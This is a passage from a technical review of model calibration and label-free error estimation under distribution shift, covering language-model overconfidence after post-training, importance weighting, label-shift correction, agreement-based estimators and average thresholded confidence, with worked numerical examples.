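Familiarity helped under both shifts, but on corrupted data the choice of calibrator mattered more. Switching from temperature scaling to isotonic regression reduced error by almost three points, while adding density to either reduced it by less than one. In Singapore, adding density cut isotonic regression's error by more than a quarter. Even the best method had more than twice as much error on corrupted data as on source data.

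The approach also depends on the features changing when the input does. In the geospatial study, encoders pretrained on satellite images had features that changed less under corruption than those of the other encoders, although their features lost just as much information about the task. A density model would have less change to detect in such features.

### What counts as a shift for a language model

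Researchers can compare a new photograph with the ImageNet training set, but they can rarely check a large language model's test data this way because the model's training data are vast and often undisclosed. A test that looks unfamiliar may include examples from the training data, which would make the model seem more robust to shift than it is.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that truly out-of-distribution data are hard to define for such models. It avoids the problem by training a small model from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typing errors, then adding errors to the test stories. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, uses images that overlap little with the training data of most open models. The paper infers that the images are unfamiliar to closed models too, but outsiders cannot check this directly.

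Besides the text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the style of the prompt, the available tools, the user's goals and the scoring rule as parts of the distribution. A model trained on thousands of questions about tax law can still face a shift when it has to search a company's files for the answer.

Many studies define shift relative to the data used to tune a model's confidence, because researchers know what that data is. For example, a study might tune on mathematics and test on trivia. This makes the experiment clear, but both subjects were probably in the pretraining data.

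### Three ways to read confidence

A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the token "B" can be used as the model's confidence in answer B. This works less well for free text, because the probability of an answer is split between different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

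One solution is to sample many answers to the same question, group them by meaning and use the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven of ten answers are Paris, the confidence is 70%. Sampling takes more computation, and a mistake that the model makes every time gets a confidence of 100%. Asking the model for a percentage takes the least computation. Users can do this with any commercial model, even if its developer does not reveal token probabilities, but the percentage is generated text and may not match the other two measures.

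### What post-training does to calibration

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare six open models before and after post-training. It measures confidence from token probabilities and calculates the ECE over all four options, so its ECE values are not directly comparable with those for image classifiers.

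| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised accuracy and made calibration worse in every case. Most of the added calibration error remained when the researchers removed the chat format, so the format was only a minor cause. They also showed each post-trained model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as a user's suggestion. Stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own. Presenting it as the user's suggestion reduced overconfidence without retraining.

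In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why base models are well calibrated. Suppose a model's samples agree 70% of the time on some kind of question, but the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. Giving that answer less probability would lower the pretraining loss, so pretraining should remove the gap if the adjustment is easy to learn. It is easy only if the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. Reasoning step by step makes this hard, and post-training with rewards does not minimise the same loss. In tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were reliably well calibrated, while post-trained models and those that reasoned first were not.

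This argument applies under shift only if the loss is nearly optimal on each test distribution separately. Nakkiran and colleagues consider this plausible when the test data resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining data. For a task unlike anything in pretraining, the theory gives no reason to expect calibration.

Adapting a model to a single task can have a similar effect. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked a convolutional network, a vision transformer and Llama 3 8B during training or fine-tuning. In all three, ECE reached its minimum early and then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. In *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that fine-tuning CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, can make its confidence match its accuracy less closely, particularly on classes absent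 from the fine-tuning data.

### Language models on unfamiliar tasks

Confidence measures often still rank answers usefully on a new subject but give the wrong probabilities. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) tested several measures on factual questions after training on mathematics. Agreement across samples gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 74% of the time (an AUROC of 0.739), but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.322. Someone could use these confidence scores to decide which answers to check first, but not to estimate how many are wrong.

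Tuning on one kind of data sometimes improves calibration on another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted calibrators to mathematics problems in one group of languages and tested them in another. The best calibrator that needed only one answer per question had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. Another calibrator, which adjusted token probabilities, did well on its source data but did worse than no calibration when fitted on one mathematics dataset and tested on another. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to give confidence on mathematics problems, and both had lower ECE than the best competing method on science and trivia questions. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, did not consistently keep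 their gains on programming and factual questions.

Outsiders don't know what data the leading commercial models were tuned on, so researchers write new questions or use problems without known answers. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions that one of the researchers had written by hand. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each question had four options, so guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875, calculated on the chosen answer alone.

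Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by a person with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their true chance of being right. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was one of the newest Google models in the test. It was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and words from books but slightly underconfident about the unknowable facts.

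*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models' performance on clean input and on input where the relevant evidence was buried. GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Those answers had an average confidence of about 98% in both conditions, but only 83% were correct on clean input and 81% on buried evidence. Most of its overconfidence was therefore present even on clean input. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean input and became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

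The largest gap between estimated and actual success appeared in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to estimate its chance on each. After they removed unclear problems and those already solved, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, whereas a constant forecast of 10.3% would have had a Brier score of 0.093.

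The estimates were still somewhat informative. The model resolved three of the eight problems it rated between 80% and 89%, but only two of the 42 it rated below 60%. The AUROC was 0.714, though nine successes, some of them on linked problems, are too few to measure it precisely. The results probably exaggerate the model's general overconfidence, because even a forecaster whose errors balance out over all conjectures would tend to overestimate its chances on those it picks as most promising. However, the error on these selected problems is the relevant one for a mathematician choosing from the model's own list.

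### What determines whether calibration survives

No architecture has been best calibrated on every kind of data. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was a major cause of the differences in calibration they found, because changing the pretraining data had little effect. For one convolutional network, raising the number of pretraining images from 1.3 million to 300 million left the ECE on ordinary images at about 0.018 after temperature scaling. But when Hekler and colleagues adapted pretrained networks to four sets of medical images, including X-rays and ultrasound, convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers.

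Pretraining appears to matter more in the geospatial study, where encoders pretrained on satellite images had higher average ECE than those pretrained on everyday photographs for every combination of corruption and strength. The groups also differed in architecture, size and training method, so Lehmann and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the pretraining images alone. Training on everyday photographs often includes artificially blurred and recoloured copies, which may have prepared those encoders for the corruptions. The evidence on post-training is stronger because each comparison used the same architecture and pretraining, although MMLU does not test a shift.

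The type of shift can matter more than any of these factors. At the third level of each corruption, 13 of the 16 geospatial encoders had an ECE below 0.2 under motion blur, while seven had an ECE above 0.6 under sensor noise. The levels are not equally severe across corruptions, but the ranking of encoders also changed. Swin-Tiny, a small transformer, was the best calibrated encoder under cloud but only average under motion blur.

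Good calibration on source data does not reliably predict good calibration under shift. The geospatial encoders' ECE rankings on clean images and at the third level of cloud were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's τ of 0.07 (1 means the rankings agree completely, and about 0 means they are unrelated). Minderer and colleagues found much better agreement, perhaps because their models ranged from AlexNet to the best of 2021, while the geospatial encoders were nearly equal on clean images. When the candidates are that close, developers need labelled examples of the expected shift, or a realistic simulation of it, to tell which will stay calibrated.

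## When error can be estimated without labels

People often have to decide whether to use a model before they have labelled data from the target distribution. A hospital considering a diagnostic model may have the developer's labelled test data and records of its own recent patients, but no confirmed diagnoses for those patients. It would have to estimate the target risk from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs.

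Unlabelled target inputs show how often each kind of input occurs, but not which labels go with them. Estimating the model's expected losses on those inputs therefore requires an assumption about what the source and target distributions have in common.

### Why an assumption is necessary

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that more labeled source data and unlabeled target data cannot replace assumptions about the shift. Even a tester who knows the source joint distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly can work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if those assumptions uniquely determine the probability of each label given each target input.

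If only one set of label probabilities fits what the tester knows, the tester can use it to compute the error of any classifier. If more than one set fits, the tester cannot do this for every classifier. Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and two sets of label probabilities, A and B, that both fit. Now build a classifier that answers 0 wherever A gives class 1 a higher probability than B does, and 1 wherever A gives it a lower one. On every input where A and B differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong if A is true than if B is, so its overall error rate is also higher under A. But the tester's data are the same either way, so no calculation on them can give the right error rate in both cases. The differences between A and B might cancel for some other classifier, but the tester would have to know that they do.

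So no single method can work for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which each input is a number and the inputs from each of two classes follow their own bell curve. The target inputs are a mixture of the same two curves in new proportions. Label shift and covariate shift both fit these observations exactly, but they imply different error rates for most classifiers.

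A simpler version uses a single symptom. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have an infection, 90% of infected patients cough, and 30% of the others do. A model predicts infection for everyone who coughs. Later, the share of patients who cough rises from 60% to 78%. The table shows what this could mean for every 1,000 patients.

| | Source | Later, under covariate shift | Later, under label shift |
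|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who cough | 600 | 780 | 780 |
| Patients who cough but are not infected | 150 | 195 | 60 |
| Infected patients who do not cough | 50 | 27.5 | 80 |
| Model's error rate | 20% | 22.25% | 14% |

The error rate rises under one assumption and falls under the other. Counting more coughs would not show which assumption is correct, but medical knowledge might. Infections cause coughs, which makes label shift more plausible here. The same limit applies to average thresholded confidence, the practical estimator that Garg and colleagues propose. They acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts.

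### Importance weighting under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the model's expected loss on a given input is the same in the source and target distributions. A tester can therefore measure losses on source data and correct only for how often each input occurs. With *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) again as the source and target probabilities of an input *x*,

target risk = sum over *x* of *q*(*x*) × loss at *x* = sum over *x* of *p*(*x*) × (*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) × loss at *x*

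The last expression is an average over the source distribution in which each loss is multiplied by the importance weight *w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). The tester can estimate it from *n* labelled source examples:

weighted test error = (*w*₁ × loss on example 1 + … + *w*ₙ × loss on example *n*) / *n*

In the earlier example, the share of easy cases fell from 90% to 50%, so each easy case gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.556. The share of hard cases rose from 10% to 50%, so each hard case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Among 10,000 source cases, the model makes about 450 errors on the 9,000 easy ones and 300 on the 1,000 hard ones. The weighted test error is (0.556 × 450 + 5 × 300) / 10,000 = 17.5%, which equals the target risk.

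The estimate is right on average but less precise than a test on 10,000 target cases, because half of the total weight rests on 1,000 hard ones. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of labelled target cases that would be about equally informative:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here it is 10,000² / (9,000 × 0.556² + 1,000 × 5²), or about 3,600. Even this figure is too high. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the formula for an estimator that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*, and treats the squared deviations of the quantity being averaged as unrelated to the weights. That assumption fails in the example, because the loss varies more among the heavily weighted hard cases. An exact calculation shows that the sample is worth about 2,000 target cases, or 2,500 if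 the tester divides by the sum of the weights. The 95% margin around 17.5% is then about 1.7 or 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 10,000 labelled target cases.

The problem gets worse as the number of input features grows. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) shows that in large samples the effective share of the data approaches one divided by the average weight of a target input, and that adding a feature can never increase this share. If five independent features each shifted as much as difficulty does in the example, the share would be 0.36⁵, and 10,000 cases would have an effective sample size of about 60. With eight such features, it would be about three.

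Maia Polo and Vicente recommend reducing the number of features before weighting. In the easy and hard example, one feature is enough because the error rate within each group stays the same. But if a tester drops a feature that affects the loss, and that feature's distribution changes among otherwise similar inputs, the weights will no longer correct the estimate.

Testers also have to estimate the weights, since they rarely know either distribution. A common method is to train a second classifier on equal numbers of source and target inputs to predict which distribution each came from. If it gives an input an 80% probability of coming from the target, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This weight is accurate only if the second classifier's probabilities are accurate.

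### Target inputs outside the source's range

Importance weighting requires every input that occurs in the target distribution to be possible in the source distribution. Suppose 10% of deployment cases are of a new kind, absent from the source data, and the rest are half easy and half hard. The weighted sum omits the new cases and gives 0.45 × 5% + 0.45 × 30% = 15.75%. The true error rate could be anywhere from 15.75%, if the model gets every new case right, to 25.75%, if it gets them all wrong.

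With correct weights, the omission is detectable because the weights of the source examples average 0.9 instead of 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights hides the omission and gives 17.5%, which would be correct only if the new cases had the same error rate as the others.

Inputs that are very rare in the source data make the estimate unstable. If a kind of input makes up one in 100,000 source cases but 10% of target cases, its weight is 10,000. A test set of 10,000 source cases has about a 90% chance of containing no such inputs. If it contains one and the model gets it wrong, that error adds 100 percentage points to the estimate.

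A tester can look for such gaps by comparing the source and target inputs, although rare inputs are easy to miss. The tester cannot test the covariate shift assumption itself without target labels, because it concerns the probability of a label given the input.

### Outcomes recorded only for some cases

Source data may also lack labels, and often not at random. Lenders learn whether a borrower repays only if they approve the loan, and a hospital learns a test result only if a doctor orders the test. This is the selective labels problem. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, showed how to estimate target risk when it occurs together with covariate shift. Their formula adds a second weight:

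target risk = source average of (*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) × (*D*/*s*(*x*)) × loss

Here *D* is 1 if the source data include the case's outcome and 0 if not, and *s*(*x*) is the probability that a source case with input *x* has a recorded outcome. If that probability is 20%, a case with a recorded outcome counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar cases without one.

Suppose doctors order the test that reveals the outcome for 80% of the easy source cases but only 20% of the hard ones. Of the 10,000 cases, 7,200 easy ones and 200 hard ones then have known outcomes, with 360 and 60 errors respectively. The table shows the error estimates under different corrections, each calculated as the weighted number of errors divided by the sum of the weights.

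| Correction | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7% |
| For selection only | 7.5% |
| For covariate shift only | 10% |
| For both | 17.5% |

Only the last estimate is right, and it depends heavily on 200 hard cases, each with a weight of 25. The 7,400 recorded outcomes have an effective sample size of about 780 by the usual formula.

Ulichney and Coston reduce this instability with a method called double machine learning. They use labelled source cases to fit a model that predicts the loss from the input, then average its predictions over the target inputs. They correct this average with the model's weighted prediction errors on separate labelled source cases. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in the predicted losses. For example, if the weights were 10% too high everywhere and the predicted losses were five percentage points too low, the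 estimate would be off by half a percentage point.

They tested the method on records from American intensive care units. In one experiment they used real patients but simulated the outcomes, so that they knew the true risk. Older patients had a higher risk of a bad outcome and were less likely to have it recorded. The researchers trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. Their method had the least bias at all three. Correcting for covariate shift alone overestimated the error, and the overestimate grew as recording depended more on patients' characteristics. A simpler method did about as well at two of the hospitals in total error, which includes random variation as well as bias, and the results at the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

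They also applied the method to real laboratory results, such as raised levels of BNP, a hormone associated with heart strain. For BNP, the estimates that ignored covariate shift were significantly lower than theirs at two of the three hospitals. Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth, because the outcomes of untested patients are unknown.

The method assumes that, among source patients with the same recorded characteristics, whether an outcome was recorded is unrelated to what it was. This assumption fails if doctors order tests for patients who look unwell in ways that the records omit. In simulations with such a hidden variable, every method Ulichney and Coston tried became more biased as the variable's influence grew. They note that one cannot use the available data to directly test this assumption or the covariate shift assumption, but can partly test whether every kind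 of source patient has some chance of a recorded outcome.

Human decisions offer another partial check. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) compares two models. One is trained on the outcomes of cases that people selected for investigation, and the other is trained to predict which cases they select. If the first model predicts high risk for cases that experts confidently reject, either it or the experts must be wrong. In the paper's real data, the two models mostly agreed on the cases that experts confidently reject. This agreement is reassuring if the experts are good, but a model and experts that make the same mistakes would also agree.

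### Label shift and the confusion matrix

Under label shift, the weights depend on the class instead of the input. Each example of class *j* has the weight

*w*ⱼ = target frequency of class *j* / source frequency of class *j*

The difficulty is that the target classes are unobserved. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, recover their frequencies from the model's own predictions. Because the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so does the rate at which a fixed model confuses one class with another. For each predicted class *i*,

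target frequency of prediction *i* = sum over classes *j* of *C*ᵢⱼ × *w*ⱼ

where *C*ᵢⱼ is the share of source examples that belong to class *j* and that the model assigns to class *i*. The table of these shares is the confusion matrix. The tester can measure it on labelled source data and the left-hand side on unlabelled target data. With *k* classes, this gives *k* equations for *k* unknown weights.

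In the infection example, where 78% of later patients cough, the equations are

0.78 = 0.45 × *w*(infected) + 0.15 × *w*(not infected)

0.22 = 0.05 × *w*(infected) + 0.35 × *w*(not infected)

The solution is 1.6 for infected patients and 0.4 for uninfected ones, so the infected share has risen from 50% to 80%. In the source data, missed infections make up 5% of all cases and false alarms 15%. The estimated target error is therefore 1.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 14%, as in the earlier table.

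Lipton and colleagues introduce the method with the example of a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and in its first months of use it predicts pneumonia for about the same share. In January it predicts pneumonia for 5%. Suppose, to add figures to their example, that the model detects 60% of pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm for 0.04% of other patients. The equations then imply that 8.3% of the January patients have pneumonia. The model's error rate has risen from 0.08% to about 3.3%, almost entirely because of missed cases.

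The model doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated for this to work, and the tester doesn't have to estimate the distribution of X-ray images. But the source data must include every class that occurs in the target, and the model must distinguish between the classes. In the infection example, the model predicts infection for 90% of infected patients and 30% of the others, and estimating the infected share involves dividing by the difference, 0.6. If the rates were 52% and 48%, the divisor would be 0.04, and an error of one percentage point in the observed frequency would become an error of 25 points in the estimated share.

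The general error bound has the same structure. With *n* labelled source examples and *m* unlabelled target examples, and with high probability once *n* is large enough,

squared error of the weights ≤ (constant / σ²) × (‖*w*‖² × log *n* / *n* + *k* × log *m* / *m*)

where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared true weights. The number σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. It is zero if the matrix cannot be inverted, as when the model cannot tell two classes apart. Sampling error can even produce negative weights for classes that are rare in the target. If the model predicted infection for only 28% of later patients, the solution would be an infected share of −3%. When Lipton and colleagues use the weights to retrain a classifier, they replace negative ones with zero.

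Unlabelled data can sometimes refute label shift. If the assumption holds, source examples weighted by the estimated *w*ⱼ should resemble the target inputs in every respect. For example, if 60% of infected patients and 10% of the others have a fever, then with 80% of patients infected, half of all patients should have a fever. If the clinic finds that only 35% do, the label shift assumption is wrong. This check needs information that the equations have not already used, because weights estimated from coughs alone always reproduce the observed share of patients with a cough.

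Passing the test does not confirm label shift. In Garg and colleagues' example, the target inputs are an exact mixture of the two source classes, so they would pass even if the real change were covariate shift. If an unobserved factor affects both inputs and labels, neither assumption may hold.

### Classifiers with independent errors

A third approach relies on independence between several sources of evidence about the same label, and needs no source data at all. Suppose three classifiers each answer yes or no, and their errors are independent of one another. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are *a* and *b*,

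agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

If the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of inputs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2*a* − 1)² = 0.64 for the first classifier. Its accuracy is therefore 0.9, and the same method gives 0.8 for the second and 0.7 for the third, all without labels.

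Two-class classifiers with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates as ones with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, because reversing every answer does not change which classifiers agree. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) resolves this ambiguity by assuming that most of the classifiers do better than chance. Its method also allows a classifier to have different error rates on the two classes. The errors must then be independent within each class, and the method uses the joint behaviour of triples of classifiers as well as pairs.

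With three classifiers, there are three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, so the data can hardly contradict the independence assumption. With four, there are six rates and four unknowns, so the data can test it. Jaffe and colleagues show that the covariances between independent classifiers follow a simple pattern, and a clear departure from it is evidence of dependence. A good fit is weaker evidence of independence. If classifiers meant to recognise cows actually recognised grass, their errors about grass might be independent, and the method would estimate how well they recognise grass.

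Shared errors make classifiers look more accurate than they are. Three classifiers that are each right 80% of the time and err independently agree in pairs on 68% of inputs. If shared errors raise this agreement to 90%, an estimate that assumes independence gives each classifier an accuracy of about 95%. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that errors may be nearly independent among advisers who have not communicated, or among algorithms that use different designs or sources of information.

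Language models do not meet this condition well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are substantially correlated, and more so between accurate models. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In a small exploratory comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic both gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence.

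### Independent parts of one input

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extended this idea to a single model and to losses other than the 0-1 loss. They assume that each input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent of one another once the label is known. The loss must also separate into contributions from the three views:

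loss = *A*(*x*) − *f*₁(*x*₁, *y*) − *f*₂(*x*₂, *y*) − *f*₃(*x*₃, *y*)

where *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the views and *y* is the true label. For example, three neural networks might each look at one view and score every class. If the model adds their scores and applies the softmax, its negative log-likelihood has this form. *A*(*x*) is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, which anyone can compute without the label, and each *f* is the score that one network gives to the true class.

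The missing quantity is the average score of the true class. Let π*ⱼ* be the target frequency of class *j*, and let *M*ᵥ(*i*, *j*) be the average score that view *v* gives to class *i* when the true class is *j*. Within a class the views are independent, so the average of a product of their scores equals the product of the averages. Averaging over the classes gives three sets of moment equations:

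average score of class *a* from view *v* = sum over *j* of π*ⱼ* *M*ᵥ(*a*, *j*)

average of (score of *a* from view *v* × score of *b* from view *u*) = sum over *j* of π*ⱼ* *M*ᵥ(*a*, *j*) *M*ᵤ(*b*, *j*), for different views *v* and *u*

average of (score of *a* from view 1 × score of *b* from view 2 × score of *c* from view 3) = sum over *j* of π*ⱼ* *M*₁(*a*, *j*) *M*₂(*b*, *j*) *M*₃(*c*, *j*)

The left-hand sides are averages over unlabelled target data. An algorithm called tensor decomposition solves the equations for π and *M*, and the risk follows:

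risk = average of *A*(*x*) − sum over *j* of π*ⱼ* × (*M*₁(*j*, *j*) + *M*₂(*j*, *j*) + *M*₃(*j*, *j*))

With ten classes, three views give 1,330 equations for about 310 unknowns. The surplus equations allow a partial test of independence, since a poor fit would be evidence against it. Two views would give only 120 equations for about 210 unknowns, and Steinhardt and Liang note that exact recovery is then impossible.

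To estimate π and *M* to within an error ε with probability 1 − δ, the method needs

*m* = polynomial(*k*, 1/π_min, 1/λ, τ) × log(2/δ) / ε²

unlabelled examples. As with labelled data, halving the error takes four times as many. The polynomial grows with the number of classes *k*, the rarity of the rarest class (1/π_min) and the size of the scores (τ). It also grows as λ shrinks, which happens when the average scores barely distinguish some classes. The number of examples doesn't depend on the number of features or on how far the target is from the source.

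No amount of unlabelled data can show whether the labels have been swapped. If a model learns to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1 and the two names are then swapped, all its correct answers become wrong even though the images haven't changed. The equations identify the classes but not their names, so the method assigns the names that give the lowest risk. This "optimistic risk" equals the true risk if the model's scores still match the correct labels on average, but a model that had become systematically wrong could appear accurate.

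Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits that they had altered to satisfy the assumption. To make each image, they picked three pictures of the same digit and took every third pixel from each, which made the three sets of pixels independent given the digit. They trained a model on 10,000 such images, then changed the brightness of each pixel in the test images by an amount that depended on its distance from the centre. The method estimated the model's risk accurately across a range of distortions, using 10,000 unlabelled test images.

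The experiment confirms that the equations can be solved with a realistic amount of data, but it does not show that natural images satisfy them. In an ordinary picture of a 4, the style of one stroke helps predict the style of the others, so the parts are dependent even when the digit is known. Steinhardt and Liang show that independence within finer subclasses, such as different ways of writing a 4, can be enough if the scores also distinguish those subclasses. They leave open whether the risk can be estimated when the views remain partly dependent.

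## Predicting accuracy from model confidence and agreement

Few real inputs split into three independent views, and testers often cannot tell whether a shift is closer to covariate shift or label shift. Common estimators for neural networks therefore start from quantities computed on unlabelled target inputs, such as the model's confidence or how often two models agree. Garg and colleagues proved that no method works for every shift, so these estimators still need an assumption, usually about how the model behaves on the new data, which is hard to check without labels.

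### Average confidence and difference of confidences

The table shows an invented model's confidence on ten labelled source inputs and ten unlabelled target inputs, with each set sorted from highest to lowest. The two inputs in each row are unrelated.

| Source confidence | Right answer? | Target confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | yes | 98% |
| 98% | yes | 96% |
| 97% | yes | 92% |
| 95% | yes | 88% |
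| 93% | yes | 81% |
| 90% | no | 78% |
| 86% | yes | 74% |
| 80% | yes | 66% |
| 70% | no | 60% |
| 55% | no | 47% |

The simplest estimate of target accuracy is the average confidence on target inputs, which is 78% here. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) proved that if the model is calibrated on the target data, this estimate is unbiased and converges to the true accuracy as inputs accumulate. They also derived an interval for it. If each prediction is right with a probability *c* equal to its confidence, the variance of the number of right answers is the sum of *c*(1 − *c*). This gives accuracy a standard deviation of 12 percentage points on the ten target inputs, and it would give 1.2 points on a thousand similar inputs.

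The interval allows for chance but not for miscalibration. The invented model is right on 70% of the source inputs with an average confidence of 86.3%, so it is overconfident before any shift. The difference of confidences corrects for this:

estimated target accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence)

The estimate is 70% − (86.3% − 78%) = 61.7%. It assumes the model is exactly as overconfident on target data as on source data. In the 2019 benchmark, overconfidence usually grew with the shift. If it does so here, both estimates are too high.

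In Kivimäki and colleagues' experiments, the errors of confidence-based estimators often correlated strongly with the model's calibration error on the new data. When the model was well calibrated, plain average confidence sometimes beat more elaborate methods.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues' own estimator, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses the source data to find a cut-off:

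1. Count the model's errors on the labelled source data. Here there are three.
2. Choose a threshold with the same number of source inputs below it. Any value between 80% and 86% will do, such as 83%.
3. Count the target inputs below that threshold. There are six, so the estimated error rate is 60% and the estimated accuracy is 40%.

The same twenty confidences have now produced estimates of 78%, 61.7% and 40%, and only target labels could show which is closest.

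The threshold does not have to separate right answers from wrong ones. On the source data, one wrong answer is above it (at 90%) and one right answer is below it (at 80%), and they cancel. In general, the errors consist of wrong answers below the threshold and wrong answers above it, while the inputs below the threshold consist of wrong answers and right ones. Subtracting gives

true error rate − estimated error rate = share wrong and above the threshold − share right and below it

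ATC assumes that these two shares stay equal on the target data. This can hold even if the model is badly calibrated, but it fails if the shift produces many confident errors.

Garg and colleagues proved that ATC works in a simple two-class model with a linear classifier. One feature always indicates the correct class, and a second, spurious feature is only correlated with it. The classifier makes errors only when the spurious feature indicates the wrong class. The two features then conflict, which makes the classifier less confident than when they agree. The threshold falls among these conflicting cases, and ATC remains correct however common they become. But if the range of the reliable feature shrinks on the target, ATC overestimates accuracy. The proof also requires the classifier to give the reliable feature some weight, since otherwise a conflict between the features would not lower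 its confidence.

The table gives average absolute errors, in percentage points, from Garg and colleagues' experiments after temperature scaling on source data. The version of ATC shown uses negative entropy, which measures how concentrated the class probabilities are, instead of the top probability.

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 0.80 |
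| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.91 | 11.08 | 3.87 |
| Amazon reviews by new writers | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.59 |
| Entity-13, novel subpopulations | 21.64 | 21.22 | 6.63 |
| Entity-30, novel subpopulations | 26.27 | 25.42 | 10.57 |
| Living-17, novel subpopulations | 26.11 | 25.73 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, novel subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.31 | 18.26 |

The last four rows are for tests in which ImageNet categories are grouped into broader classes and the test images show kinds of object absent from training, as if a model were trained to recognize dogs using some breeds and tested on others. ATC is still the best of the three methods on these tests, but its average error ranges from 6.6 to 18.3 points, and errors near the top of that range are too large for most decisions about whether to use a model.

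Garg and colleagues used labelled shifts of familiar subpopulations to fit a regression from the difference of confidences to accuracy. On novel subpopulations in Living-17, this cut the method's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, which was still higher than ATC's error of 10.2 points without those labels.

### Disagreement between two training runs

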